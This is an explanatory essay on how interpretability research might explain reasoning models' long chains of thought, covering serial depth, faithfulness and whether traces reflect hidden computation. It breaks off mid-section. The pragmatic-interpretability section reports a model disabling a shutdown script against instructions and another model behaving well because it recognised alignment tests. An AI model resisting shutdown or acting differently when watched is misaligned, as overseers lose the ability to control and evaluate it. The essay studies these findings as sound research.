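# What counts as an explanation of a reasoning model's multi-step computation: open questions in interpretability

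## What happens when a reasoning model works through a problem?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. In that working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, it may try an approach, check it and drop it for another. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers developed most of its methods for a single run of a network. But a reasoning model runs thousands of times before it finishes one answer. Largely for that reason, researchers have not agreed on what an explanation of all those runs together should look like, or how to tell a right explanation from a wrong one.

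### The generation loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at each position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, with weights that the network computes afresh for every text. A small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors produced along the way are the model's activations. After the last layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. The whole computation, from the text so far to the probabilities, is called a forward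 pass.

A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1, and about 5.3 times as likely at 0.6. At temperatures near zero, the program draws the highest-scoring token almost every time.

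The program adds the drawn token to the end of the text, and the next forward pass reads the longer text. This loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the whole loop as one large circuit of chained copies of the same network. Each copy's input is the prompt and all the tokens the earlier copies produced.

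### How the models learn to write traces

Reasoning models start out as ordinary language models, which learn to predict human-written text. Developers then typically apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

The score usually depends on the final answer and not on the trace, mostly because the answer is easier to grade. A program can easily compare a number with an answer key, whereas grading thousands of tokens of working requires some judge of good reasoning, and a model can learn to get higher scores from a judge without reasoning any better. When only the answer is scored, a trace can earn the full reward without being an accurate record of anything. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement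 learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces at all, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the earlier training on human text gives some reason to expect that the tokens in a trace mean roughly what a human reader takes them to mean, although they add that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training a great deal.

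### An example: the binary digits of 66666

How many binary digits has the base-16 number 66666? Every base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so five of them suggest 20. However, the digit 6 written with four binary digits is 0110, and a zero at the front of a number does not count. The answer is therefore 19. One can check this in decimal:

6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430

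This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, and every number from 2¹⁸ up to just below 2¹⁹ has 19 binary digits.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) includes a trace in which a model works on this problem. By about the eighth sentence, the model has multiplied five by four and got 20. It then raises the possibility of a leading zero but doesn't follow it up. It converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and concludes from the powers of two that the answer is 19. It notes the conflict with its earlier 20, redoes the conversion, gets 419,430 again, and only then suggests that leading zeros might account for the difference. It goes back and forth for several more sentences after that, though a person who knew the trick would have needed only two lines to solve the problem.

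Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small 48-layer model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. They took ten hard problems from a standard mathematics dataset and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 4,208 tokens and 144.2 sentences. Since each token requires a pass through all 48 layers, and each pass can depend on the token before it, an average trace contains up to 48 × 4,208, or about 202,000, layer applications in sequence. This is an upper limit because many tokens just complete a phrase predictably, and later steps may not use them.

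### Why writing adds steps

A model can do only a limited number of dependent steps without writing anything down, even though each forward pass can look back at everything computed at earlier positions. This is because information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers. Attention carries it from earlier positions to later ones, but a result from layer 40 is available only to layer 41 and above, at its own position and at every later one. It can get back to the bottom of the stack only through a written token. In this model, a chain of dependent steps that never passes through a written token can therefore be at most 48 layers long, however long the text is. Each token that the model writes and then reads back allows another 48.

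Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this into a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of elementary operations between one point that a person can read and the next. A layer counts as more than one operation. For example, adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, even if each round does all its additions at once. They calculated upper bounds for four of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, at a text length of 256,000 tokens.

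A rough formula for standard transformers appears in Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ vector length⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

With 48 layers, vectors of about 5,000 numbers and a text of 4,208 tokens, this comes to 48 × (52 + 13 + 17) = 3,936. The length of the text hardly matters because the count depends only on its logarithm. Doubling the text adds one operation per layer, or 48 in all, whereas writing a single token allows nearly 4,000 more operations. Perhaps unsurprisingly, developers have added depth by having models write more, as Redwood Research observes, while the depth of openly available models has grown slowly.

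Complexity theory supports the same picture. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve certain inherently serial problems, such as determining whether a path joins two points in a network, once the inputs are large enough. Writing out steps gets around this limit because the number of passes through the model can grow with the problem. These results concern arbitrarily long inputs, so they do not establish which problems a particular 48-layer model can solve without writing anything down. Some also depend on conjectures that most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

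The count of layers per token is also based on the standard design. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that gains depth without writing more tokens by running the same block of layers repeatedly, a technique known as recurrent depth. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses this technique, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in the later paper version of Redwood's proposal, quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but if it is right, the standard picture still holds approximately for Astra.

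### Tools for a single forward pass

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network by breaking it into components and working out what each one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveys their methods and unsolved questions. Two basic concepts in this work are the feature and the circuit. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some property of the text, such as that the number under discussion is in base 16. A circuit is a set of components whose connections together carry out some task.

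Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to find out whether the activations contain a given piece of information. Bogdan and colleagues trained one on activations from the last layer of their 48-layer model to sort the sentences of a trace into eight kinds, such as making a plan, recalling a fact or calculating. It scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

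Researchers can test how activations affect a model's output through activation patching. They run the network on two different inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes accordingly. A variant of this method has helped researchers study questions that require two steps, such as who the mother of a certain song's singer is. Pan and colleagues describe work by Biran and others, which found that early layers identify the singer and later layers then look up the mother. Many wrong answers arose because the model finished the first step too late, when few layers remained for the second. Copying the activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the network again could correct such errors. A model gets much the same benefit when it writes out the singer's name and reads it back.

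### Five difficulties with long traces

All of these tools analyze a single forward pass. In slides for a March 2026 talk on their paper *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) briefly list five reasons why reasoning models are harder to interpret: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, the lack of gradients, and the question of what unit to analyze.

The computation involves 202,000 layer applications in series, and that length alone makes it hard to explain. A greater difficulty is that an explanation of one pass takes the text so far as given. Consider the pass in which the model works out that 18 + 1 = 19, near the middle of the printed trace. A patching experiment might show in detail how the network adds one to eighteen, but it would not explain why there was an 18 to add to. The 18 traces back through the powers of two and the figure 419,430 to the decision, 28 sentences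 earlier, to convert to decimal. Bogdan and colleagues found that the sentence stating that decision affected the answer more than any other in the trace.

A single forward pass is deterministic, so one can study it as a fixed route from input to output. A reasoning model, however, samples each token randomly, so each run follows one of many possible routes, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) emphasise. Bogdan and colleagues chose the ten problems above because the model gets them right between 25% and 75% of the time, which means that the same network given the same question sometimes reaches the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. Even from a complete account of one trace, one could not tell whether its outcome was typical. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but leaves a single route that the model may rarely take in normal use.

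Sampling also adds a discrete step to the computation. Within a pass, researchers can turn an activation up or down by any amount and watch the distribution over next tokens shift gradually. At the end of the pass, the model draws a single token from that distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, very little compared with a vector of several thousand numbers. A small change to the activations will often leave the drawn token, and therefore the text, unchanged. But it can also change the token, say from "So" to "Wait", and the rest of the trace may then be completely different.

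A gradient measures how much an output would change for a tiny change in each of the numbers that led to it. Within one forward pass, a single backward calculation gives this measure for every activation, and much of the low-compute work on finding important components relies on it. The calculation cannot get past the sampling step, because the drawn token does not vary smoothly with the scores. Sheffield and colleagues note that even during training, no gradient goes from the input of one pass back to the output of the pass before. Reinforcement learning works around this by raising the probability of whole sequences that scored well, but this does not identify which step in a given trace made the difference.

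To learn how a sentence in a reasoning trace affects what follows, researchers must run the model again from different points and compare the results, which takes a lot of computation. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 fresh continuations for each sentence they examined. At that rate, an average trace of 144 sentences would need about 14,400 continuations. If the average continuation is half as long as a trace, analysing one solution to one problem would mean generating about 30 million tokens.

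The remaining difficulty is that researchers have to define a step before they can say which steps mattered, and more computing power would not remove it. A forward pass has some obvious candidates, such as layers, attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer) and features, though researchers dispute which is right. A trace could be divided into tokens, sentences or paragraphs, or into stretches of work such as "convert the number to decimal", which covers about 20 sentences in the example. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences, on the grounds that a token is too small to be a coherent step and a paragraph is likely to combine several. That seems a sensible working choice, and the slides go further and suggest treating sentences as the replacement for intermediate activations. But the network produces one token at a time, with full stops as ordinary tokens,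 and has no layer or component that corresponds to a sentence.

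## What must an explanation of a long computation do?

Someone who asks how the model found that 66666 in base 16 has 19 binary digits could be asking several things. They might want to know about a single token, such as why the model wrote 19 after placing the number between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. Researchers could look for the parts of the network that add one to eighteen, but even a complete account of those parts would explain only the probabilities that forward pass produced. Suppose that elsewhere the network gave the word "Wait" a probability of 0.2 and the sampling program drew it. Nothing in the network explains why the program drew "Wait" instead of a likelier word, because that depended on a random number.

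The question might instead concern the whole trace, including the sentences where the model goes back and forth after it has the right answer. An explanation would then have to cover thousands of passes and random draws. Most of that detail is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know why the model answered 19 and not 20.

One could also ask why the model succeeds on this problem as often as it does. A single trace can't answer this, because some runs fail and an explanation would have to cover those too. For example, the model might usually reach 19 when it converts to decimal and usually stop at 20 when it doesn't. Another question is why training produced a model that behaves this way. The answer would describe the training data and rewards, and might not mention any activations from the run.

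### Contrasts and causes

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that many why-questions ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that the alternative, called the foil, determines what counts as an answer. On his account, the answer must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart on the side of the foil. If the foil is 20, the decision to convert to decimal is a good answer, since the model had already reached 20 and the conversion led it away from that result. The conversion explains very little if the foil is 18, because a run could convert correctly, find that the number lies above 2¹⁸, and still answer 18 by forgetting that the number has one more digit than the exponent.

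A foil, the Q in "why P rather than Q?", helps an explainer decide which few of a long trace's hundred or more sentences to keep. This is true even if, as some philosophers think, the contrast adds nothing because "P rather than Q" just means "P and not Q". Sampling supplies foils that actually happened. The same prompt can produce one run that ends in 19 and another that ends in 20, and a researcher can ask why they differ. However, the two traces may differ in nearly every sentence, so comparing them won't by itself reveal which difference mattered.

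James Woodward, another philosopher, analyzes causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second or its probability. Probability matters here because the model samples its tokens. The model might still have reached 19 without the decision to convert, but the decision counts as a cause if removing it makes 19 less likely. One can apply this standard without knowing anything about the network's parts.

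Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability researchers make causal claims whenever they say that a circuit computes something or a feature controls something, and that their evidence is often too weak. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's ladder, which has associations on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions on the next, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case, at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. For example, if activations at one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can conclude that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that the change has this effect under the tested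 conditions, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

For the binary-digit problem, researchers could ask whether traces that convert to decimal end in 19 more often, whether getting the model to convert makes 19 more likely, or whether this particular run would have ended in 20 without the conversion. They can study the effect of converting by resampling, which means generating many fresh continuations, or rollouts, from the same point. The question about the particular run is harder to answer. Researchers could rerun the model with the same random numbers, but once the text differs, the sampling program applies those numbers to different probabilities, so it is unclear what would count as the same luck. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

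### Mechanisms and levels

According to the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, an explanation should describe a mechanism, a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. Knowing that a switch controls a light doesn't meet this standard, because it leaves out how the switch does so. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability is mechanistic because it searches for mechanisms in this sense. A mechanistic explanation of the run on 66666 would have to show how the network multiplied each digit by a power of 16, added up the results, compared the sum with powers of two, and carried each result forward to the step that used it.

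Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms also sit inside other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as one activity in a larger process, or can explain the firing itself in terms of ion channels. Neither mechanism is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a network has one correct division into parts, which they find in Sharkey and colleagues' talk of carving networks at their joints. They think the choice of level depends largely on what researchers want to achieve, and that experiments alone cannot settle it.

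This fits reasoning models fairly well. Converting a number to decimal is an activity in the trace, the multiplication 6 × 4,096 is one step of it, and the passes that write the digits of 24,576 have their own mechanisms, made up of attention heads and MLPs. Causal abstraction is a formal framework for relating descriptions at different levels. Researchers can choose the description that suits their purposes, as long as it is true.

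The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why, here the number of binary digits in a base-16 number. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and how the machine represents its inputs and outputs. One procedure counts four binary digits for every base-16 digit and subtracts the leading zeros, while another converts to decimal and compares the result with powers of two. Both give 19, so they differ only at the algorithmic level and below. The implementation level concerns how the procedure runs physically, here as matrix multiplications on computer chips. Researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation level in formal terms, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,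 but they don't know the algorithm.

A reasoning model, though, uses algorithms at two scales. One carries out the conversion to decimal across hundreds of tokens, and another computes 18 + 1 within a single forward pass. Marr's scheme does not determine which of them is the model's algorithm, and a full explanation would presumably need both.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. Their example is an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. This training favours convincing text but does nothing to ensure that the text is true of the model. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may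 be the worst case.

It is easy to write a false summary of the run on 66666: the model first got 20, noticed the leading zero, and corrected its answer to 19. In the trace, leading zeros play a part only after the decimal conversion has already given 19. A reader who knew the leading-zero trick would probably find the false summary more convincing, because a person would solve the problem that way. Even an accurate summary relies on the text of the trace, which may not reflect what happened inside the network.

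*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an aim of whoever gives the explanation, not as a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, assign blame or persuade, and an explanation can persuade without being true.

Researchers can't directly observe a model's decision process and compare an explanation with it, so they test faithfulness with indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

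Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more exact definition. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer also match the model's own, over some chosen set of inputs. A program that counts four digits for every base-16 digit and subtracts leading zeros would give the same answer as the successful run, but it would not be explanatorily faithful, because the model got its answer another way. The definition is about the layers of a network, and how to extend it to a trace is unclear. One could require a match at every layer of every pass, but that would take an enormous amount of detail. Requiring a match only at certain written steps would mean first deciding what the steps are.

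### Can an explanation of a trace be mechanistic?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Each condition is worth checking against a reasoning trace.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network and accounts for the probabilities it gives to the next token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast the model with the system, which also includes the sampling program and anything else built around the network. They class reading chains of thought as system-level explanation, so an account of a whole trace, however accurate, fails the condition that an explanation be model-level. But this condition mainly reflects what the field chose to study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a historical accident that researchers settled on methods for models, and they allow that someone could study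 systems causally and mechanistically. Reasoning models loop through extra computation before answering, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect model-level explanations to be insufficient for systems that do this.

Ontic explanations refer only to things that exist. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, the explanation gives a chain of causes, but there is no aether. The tokens of a trace pass this test easily, since they exist and later passes read them. The claim that the model believed for a while that the answer was 20 is more doubtful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding's work for saying that activations represent something:

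- The activations carry the information, so that a probe can find it.
- The network uses the information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- Researchers can mislead the network by patching the information in where it does not belong.

The mere fact that the model wrote "20" would not be enough.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a chain of causes with no unexplained gaps. A summary of a trace in sentences always has gaps. For example, it may go from the decision to convert straight to 419,430 without explaining how the network did the multiplication. Describing the passes involved would fill each gap, but no reader could follow a description of all of the roughly 202,000 layer applications. Williams and colleagues' nested mechanisms suggest a solution, because an explanation can be complete at one level and leave the workings of each step to another. However,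 such an explanation would still have gaps on a strict reading of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition.

An explanation is falsifiable if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, "The decision to convert led to the answer 19" predicts that 19 will be rarer in rollouts where the model doesn't convert. "The model was checking its work" is compatible with nearly any trace, so it isn't falsifiable as it stands.

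An explanation could meet all four conditions and still be beyond anyone's understanding, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, at least for some class of systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the class for others to define and give no argument for either form, but they think interpretability faces insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form is false.

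Their main worry is that a network might rely on alien concepts that no human could grasp. Long traces raise a different worry, that a computation could consist entirely of familiar steps and still be too long to take in. But a long computation can have a short explanation. If a model finds a factor of a large number by trying one divisor after another, a single sentence describes the procedure, however many thousands of tokens it takes. If every step depended on some new detail of the steps before it, though, there might be no shorter description.

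### Judging an explanation by its use

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that completely reverse-engineering networks, which they had spent years attempting, is still far out of reach. One reason they give is that models increasingly depend on sampling, and they add that most existing techniques struggle with long chains of thought. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which have an objective result and stand in for a goal too distant to test. A proxy task can test understanding, for example by checking a prediction derived from a hypothesis about a model.

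In one of the team's own cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal, and its instructions included a warning that it would shut down after asking for the next problem. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading its chains of thought, and hypothesized that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. They then changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time.

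This test was quick and useful, and it didn't require analyzing activations. It explains how the instructions affected how often the model resisted, but it doesn't establish that the confused sentences in any given trace led to the resistance in that run. It also doesn't rule out other hypotheses, since a model that resisted shutdown unless ordered very firmly not to would have passed the same test.

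Researchers can even control a model's behaviour with very little explanation of its computation. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in their existing alignment tests, apparently because it could recognise tests. When they subtracted a pattern of activations associated with this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%, although they had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model. Nanda and colleagues take this as evidence that partial understanding is often enough, but they acknowledge it is hard to tell whether such an intervention works as intended or through side effects.

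Critics of the pragmatic view have mostly objected to its possible effects on research. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. The team replies to this sort of objection in an appendix. They concede that it might be right and that some fraction of the field should ideally follow its curiosity, but they expect that researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, so they think the marginal researcher should probably move towards pragmatism. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that requiring researchers to beat methods that ignore a model's internals selects for work that beats those methods rather than work that produces understanding.

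Joshi and colleagues' objection is more relevant to what an explanation is. They argue that success on a proxy task does not show when that success will carry over to new cases, and that a causal account can help specify this. Nanda and colleagues could answer that they test on new cases too. But tests can only include cases somebody thought to try, so relying on them alone is partly guesswork when the situation changes a great deal.

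### Six demands and a conflict

Between them, these standards make six demands on an explanation of a reasoning model's computation:

- Scope: it is clear whether the explanation concerns a token, a trace, a contrast between answers, a whole range of runs, or the effects of training.
- Faithfulness: the steps in the explanation match the steps that produced the output.
- Completeness: the explanation leaves out nothing that made a substantial difference.
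- Brevity: a person can take it in.
- Prediction: it implies what the model will do in cases that nobody has yet examined.
- Control: it identifies a change that would alter the outcome in a particular way.

No explanation is likely to do well on all six. The conflict between faithfulness and brevity is easiest to see in what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the network's computation on a given input. Such a record always exists, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. For an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' sample, it would contain a vector of about 5,000 numbers for each of 48 layers and 4,208 tokens:

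48 × 4,208 × 5,000 ≈ 1.01 billion numbers

That count includes only the vector that each layer passes on. Reading the numbers at one per second, day and night, would take 32 years. The record is faithful and complete, but someone who read it all would be no closer to knowing why the model answered 19.

A natural response is to reward explanations for being short. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose weighing accuracy against complexity:

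hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. By this definition, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score. The complete record gives the observed run a probability of 1, so the first term is 0, but the penalty for its billion numbers lowers its score.

However, anyone who has the network's weights can reproduce the whole record from a one-line instruction to run the model on the same prompt with the same settings and random seed. If the weights count as background knowledge, that instruction is short and accurate, but it explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this difficulty, observing that a zip file is shorter than the original data but not obviously easier to understand. Brevity therefore has to be judged by what a person can follow,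 and nobody has a formula for measuring that.

A researcher could instead explain the computation in one sentence: the model counted four binary digits for every base-16 digit and got 20, then converted the number to decimal and got 19. This explanation addresses why the model answered 19 and not 20, and a reader can follow it at once. But it leaves out almost everything in the record, and it could be wrong, since the conversion might not have affected the answer. Even with its billion numbers, the record can't show whether it did, because it covers only the run that happened. The researcher has to run the model again without the conversion to find out.

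## Does the reasoning trace describe the computation or carry it forward?

The one-sentence explanation of the run on 66666 comes from reading the trace as a report. This reading is based on the assumption that if the model wrote five products and a total, it must have worked out five products and added them. A trace can also be a cause of the answer, meaning that a different text would have made a different answer more likely. Or it can be a state, meaning what a computation has to store to continue.

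A trace can help cause the answer and hold state for later passes without accurately reporting the computation. The base-16 number 66666 is six times base-16 11111, and 11111 is 69,905 in decimal. Suppose the network got 419,430 by multiplying 69,905 by 6, without using the five products it had written. The written working would be a false report, but the figure 419,430 would still have led to the answer 19, and later passes would still have needed it to find the right powers of two.

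### Tokens as state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that reasoning tokens are best understood as a state. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. It makes sense to write down intermediate results, but the person might do several calculations mentally and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that look like gibberish to anyone else. Someone who read the board afterwards could easily misunderstand how the person solved the problem.

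In the formal version, the text grows by one token at a time:

S₀ = the user's input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here M is one pass of the model, including the random draw, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end of the text. Since M receives only Sₖ, Levy and colleagues conclude that only the tokens carry information from one pass to the next. Unlike a log, which describes what has already happened, a state only has to contain what the next step needs, and different computations can lead to the same state.

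To show what this means for a reader, they replace the language model with a simple function that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in many counting problems. It starts with C₀ = 1, and each later number is a sum of products of earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

Each call to the function reads the numbers so far and adds the next one. To find the sixth number, the function writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and finally 42. The last step uses all five of the earlier numbers:

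1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

Few people would call the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 an explanation of how the function got 42, because it includes none of the multiplications or additions.

The list doesn't even determine the method. A function that computed each Catalan number directly from the one before, multiplying 14 by 3 to get 42, would write the same list. A researcher could distinguish the two methods by changing the 5 to a 6 before the last step. The function that sums products would then give 44, while the other would still give 42.

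Levy and colleagues use two variants of the function to identify two misconceptions about traces. One variant computes two numbers per call and writes only the second, so it reaches 42 in three calls and writes 1, 5, 42. (They list the intermediate values as 1, 2 and 5, which does not fit the rule they describe.) The text omits half the results and all the arithmetic. They use the term "misconception of completeness" for the belief that a trace leaves nothing out.

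The other variant adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts 10 from the last number and reports 42. It works as well as the original, but someone who read the written numbers literally would misread every one. This mistake is the misconception of shared meaning, the belief that the model uses each token to encode what a reader takes it to mean.

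Completeness fails for every reasoning model, since each pass does computation that the model doesn't write down. The case against shared meaning is weaker. The example shows that a function could use a private code, but not that language models do. In the trace on 66666, the model writes 419,430 and then places it between 262,144 and 524,288, as one would expect if the model also used the figure to represent 419,430. Levy and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that training on human text discourages elaborate codes, which would take extra computation and might not resemble anything in the training data. A looser mismatch in meaning seems more likely. For example, they suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something other than reconsidering.

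How much of a computation is hidden depends heavily on whether the meaning is shared. Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations between two readable points, stays low only if the tokens count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives bounds on this depth with and without that assumption. DiffusionGemma writes by repeatedly revising draft text, whereas a standard model adds one token at a time. If people can read the drafts, the bound is 23,571 operations, about 1.1 times that of the corresponding standard model. If they can't, the bound is 608,016, nearly 29 times that of the standard model.

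Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose judging whether tokens are readable either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the tokens alone or by checking whether training directly rewarded the tokens for resembling human text. Sheffield and colleagues designed their version of the measure so that developers can calculate it before training, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect it. This is convenient, but the measure would not detect a change in how a model used its words.

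### Are the tokens the only state?

Software normally keeps a key-value cache, or KV cache, of the vectors that attention reads from earlier positions, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In practice, therefore, both the tokens and the cache persist between passes. Levy and colleagues anticipate this objection and point out that the cache carries no information beyond the tokens, because the model could rebuild it exactly from the text.

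That is correct, but it doesn't settle what later passes use. The question about 66666 contains all the information needed for the answer, 19, but someone still has to work it out. The cache contains results the network has already worked out, and later passes can read them even if no word in the trace expresses them. The whiteboard analogy leaves this out. It would be closer if the person could also find, under each word on the board, the notes they made while choosing it.

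Researchers have found such unwritten results by placing filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. Filler has nothing to do with the problem, so if it helps, the benefit must come from the extra positions rather than the content of the text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler on common benchmarks, but cautions that this might not hold for larger models. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems without writing any reasoning, and filler raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

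*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined the activations at filler positions using the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens they favour. In one task, a model had to retrieve two numbers and add them. One number appeared at early filler positions, the other at later positions, and the sum in the late layers just before the answer. Across four kinds of task, the right intermediate value was among the top two decoded tokens in 35–85% of examples. When another language model interpreted the top 50, the rate rose to 82–94%, though a longer list also makes lucky guesses more likely.

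Activations can also affect a later computation without containing any partial results. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, a 94-layer model, did better with a list of animals as filler than with Fibonacci numbers. Copying activations from the animal runs into the Fibonacci runs at layers 0 to 30 closed more than 90% of the performance gap, but the researchers caution that these early activations may merely steer the later computation.

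Filler tokens let a model compute at more positions in parallel, but no number of them can replace written reasoning. Because they are fixed in advance, they can't carry results back to the first layer, so the limit on serial depth still applies.

Levy and colleagues' claim therefore holds for long chains of steps but is misleading for short ones, where the cache can carry results that the tokens do not express. This strengthens the case against treating a trace as complete, because the results of unwritten work can remain available after the next token is produced. But it also makes their own proposal, to decode the tokens as state, harder to carry out, because a token's contribution may depend on activations at its position that a reader could not guess from the word.

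In some newer designs, the cache does add information. *HybridThinker* (2026) describes a model that runs a fixed set of special memory tokens after each reasoning step and keeps their cached activations as a summary. Soon afterwards, it drops the cached activations of the step itself. Since the memory tokens are the same every time, nobody could rebuild the summary from the tokens the model still reads without also having the text of the dropped steps.

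### Training on traces from the wrong problem

If a trace helps because its content is a valid working of the problem, a model trained on irrelevant traces should do badly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes. Each maze was a 30 × 30 grid, and each trace listed the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that at each step explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Because A\* follows exact rules, a program can check every step of a trace, which nobody can do reliably for reasoning in ordinary English.

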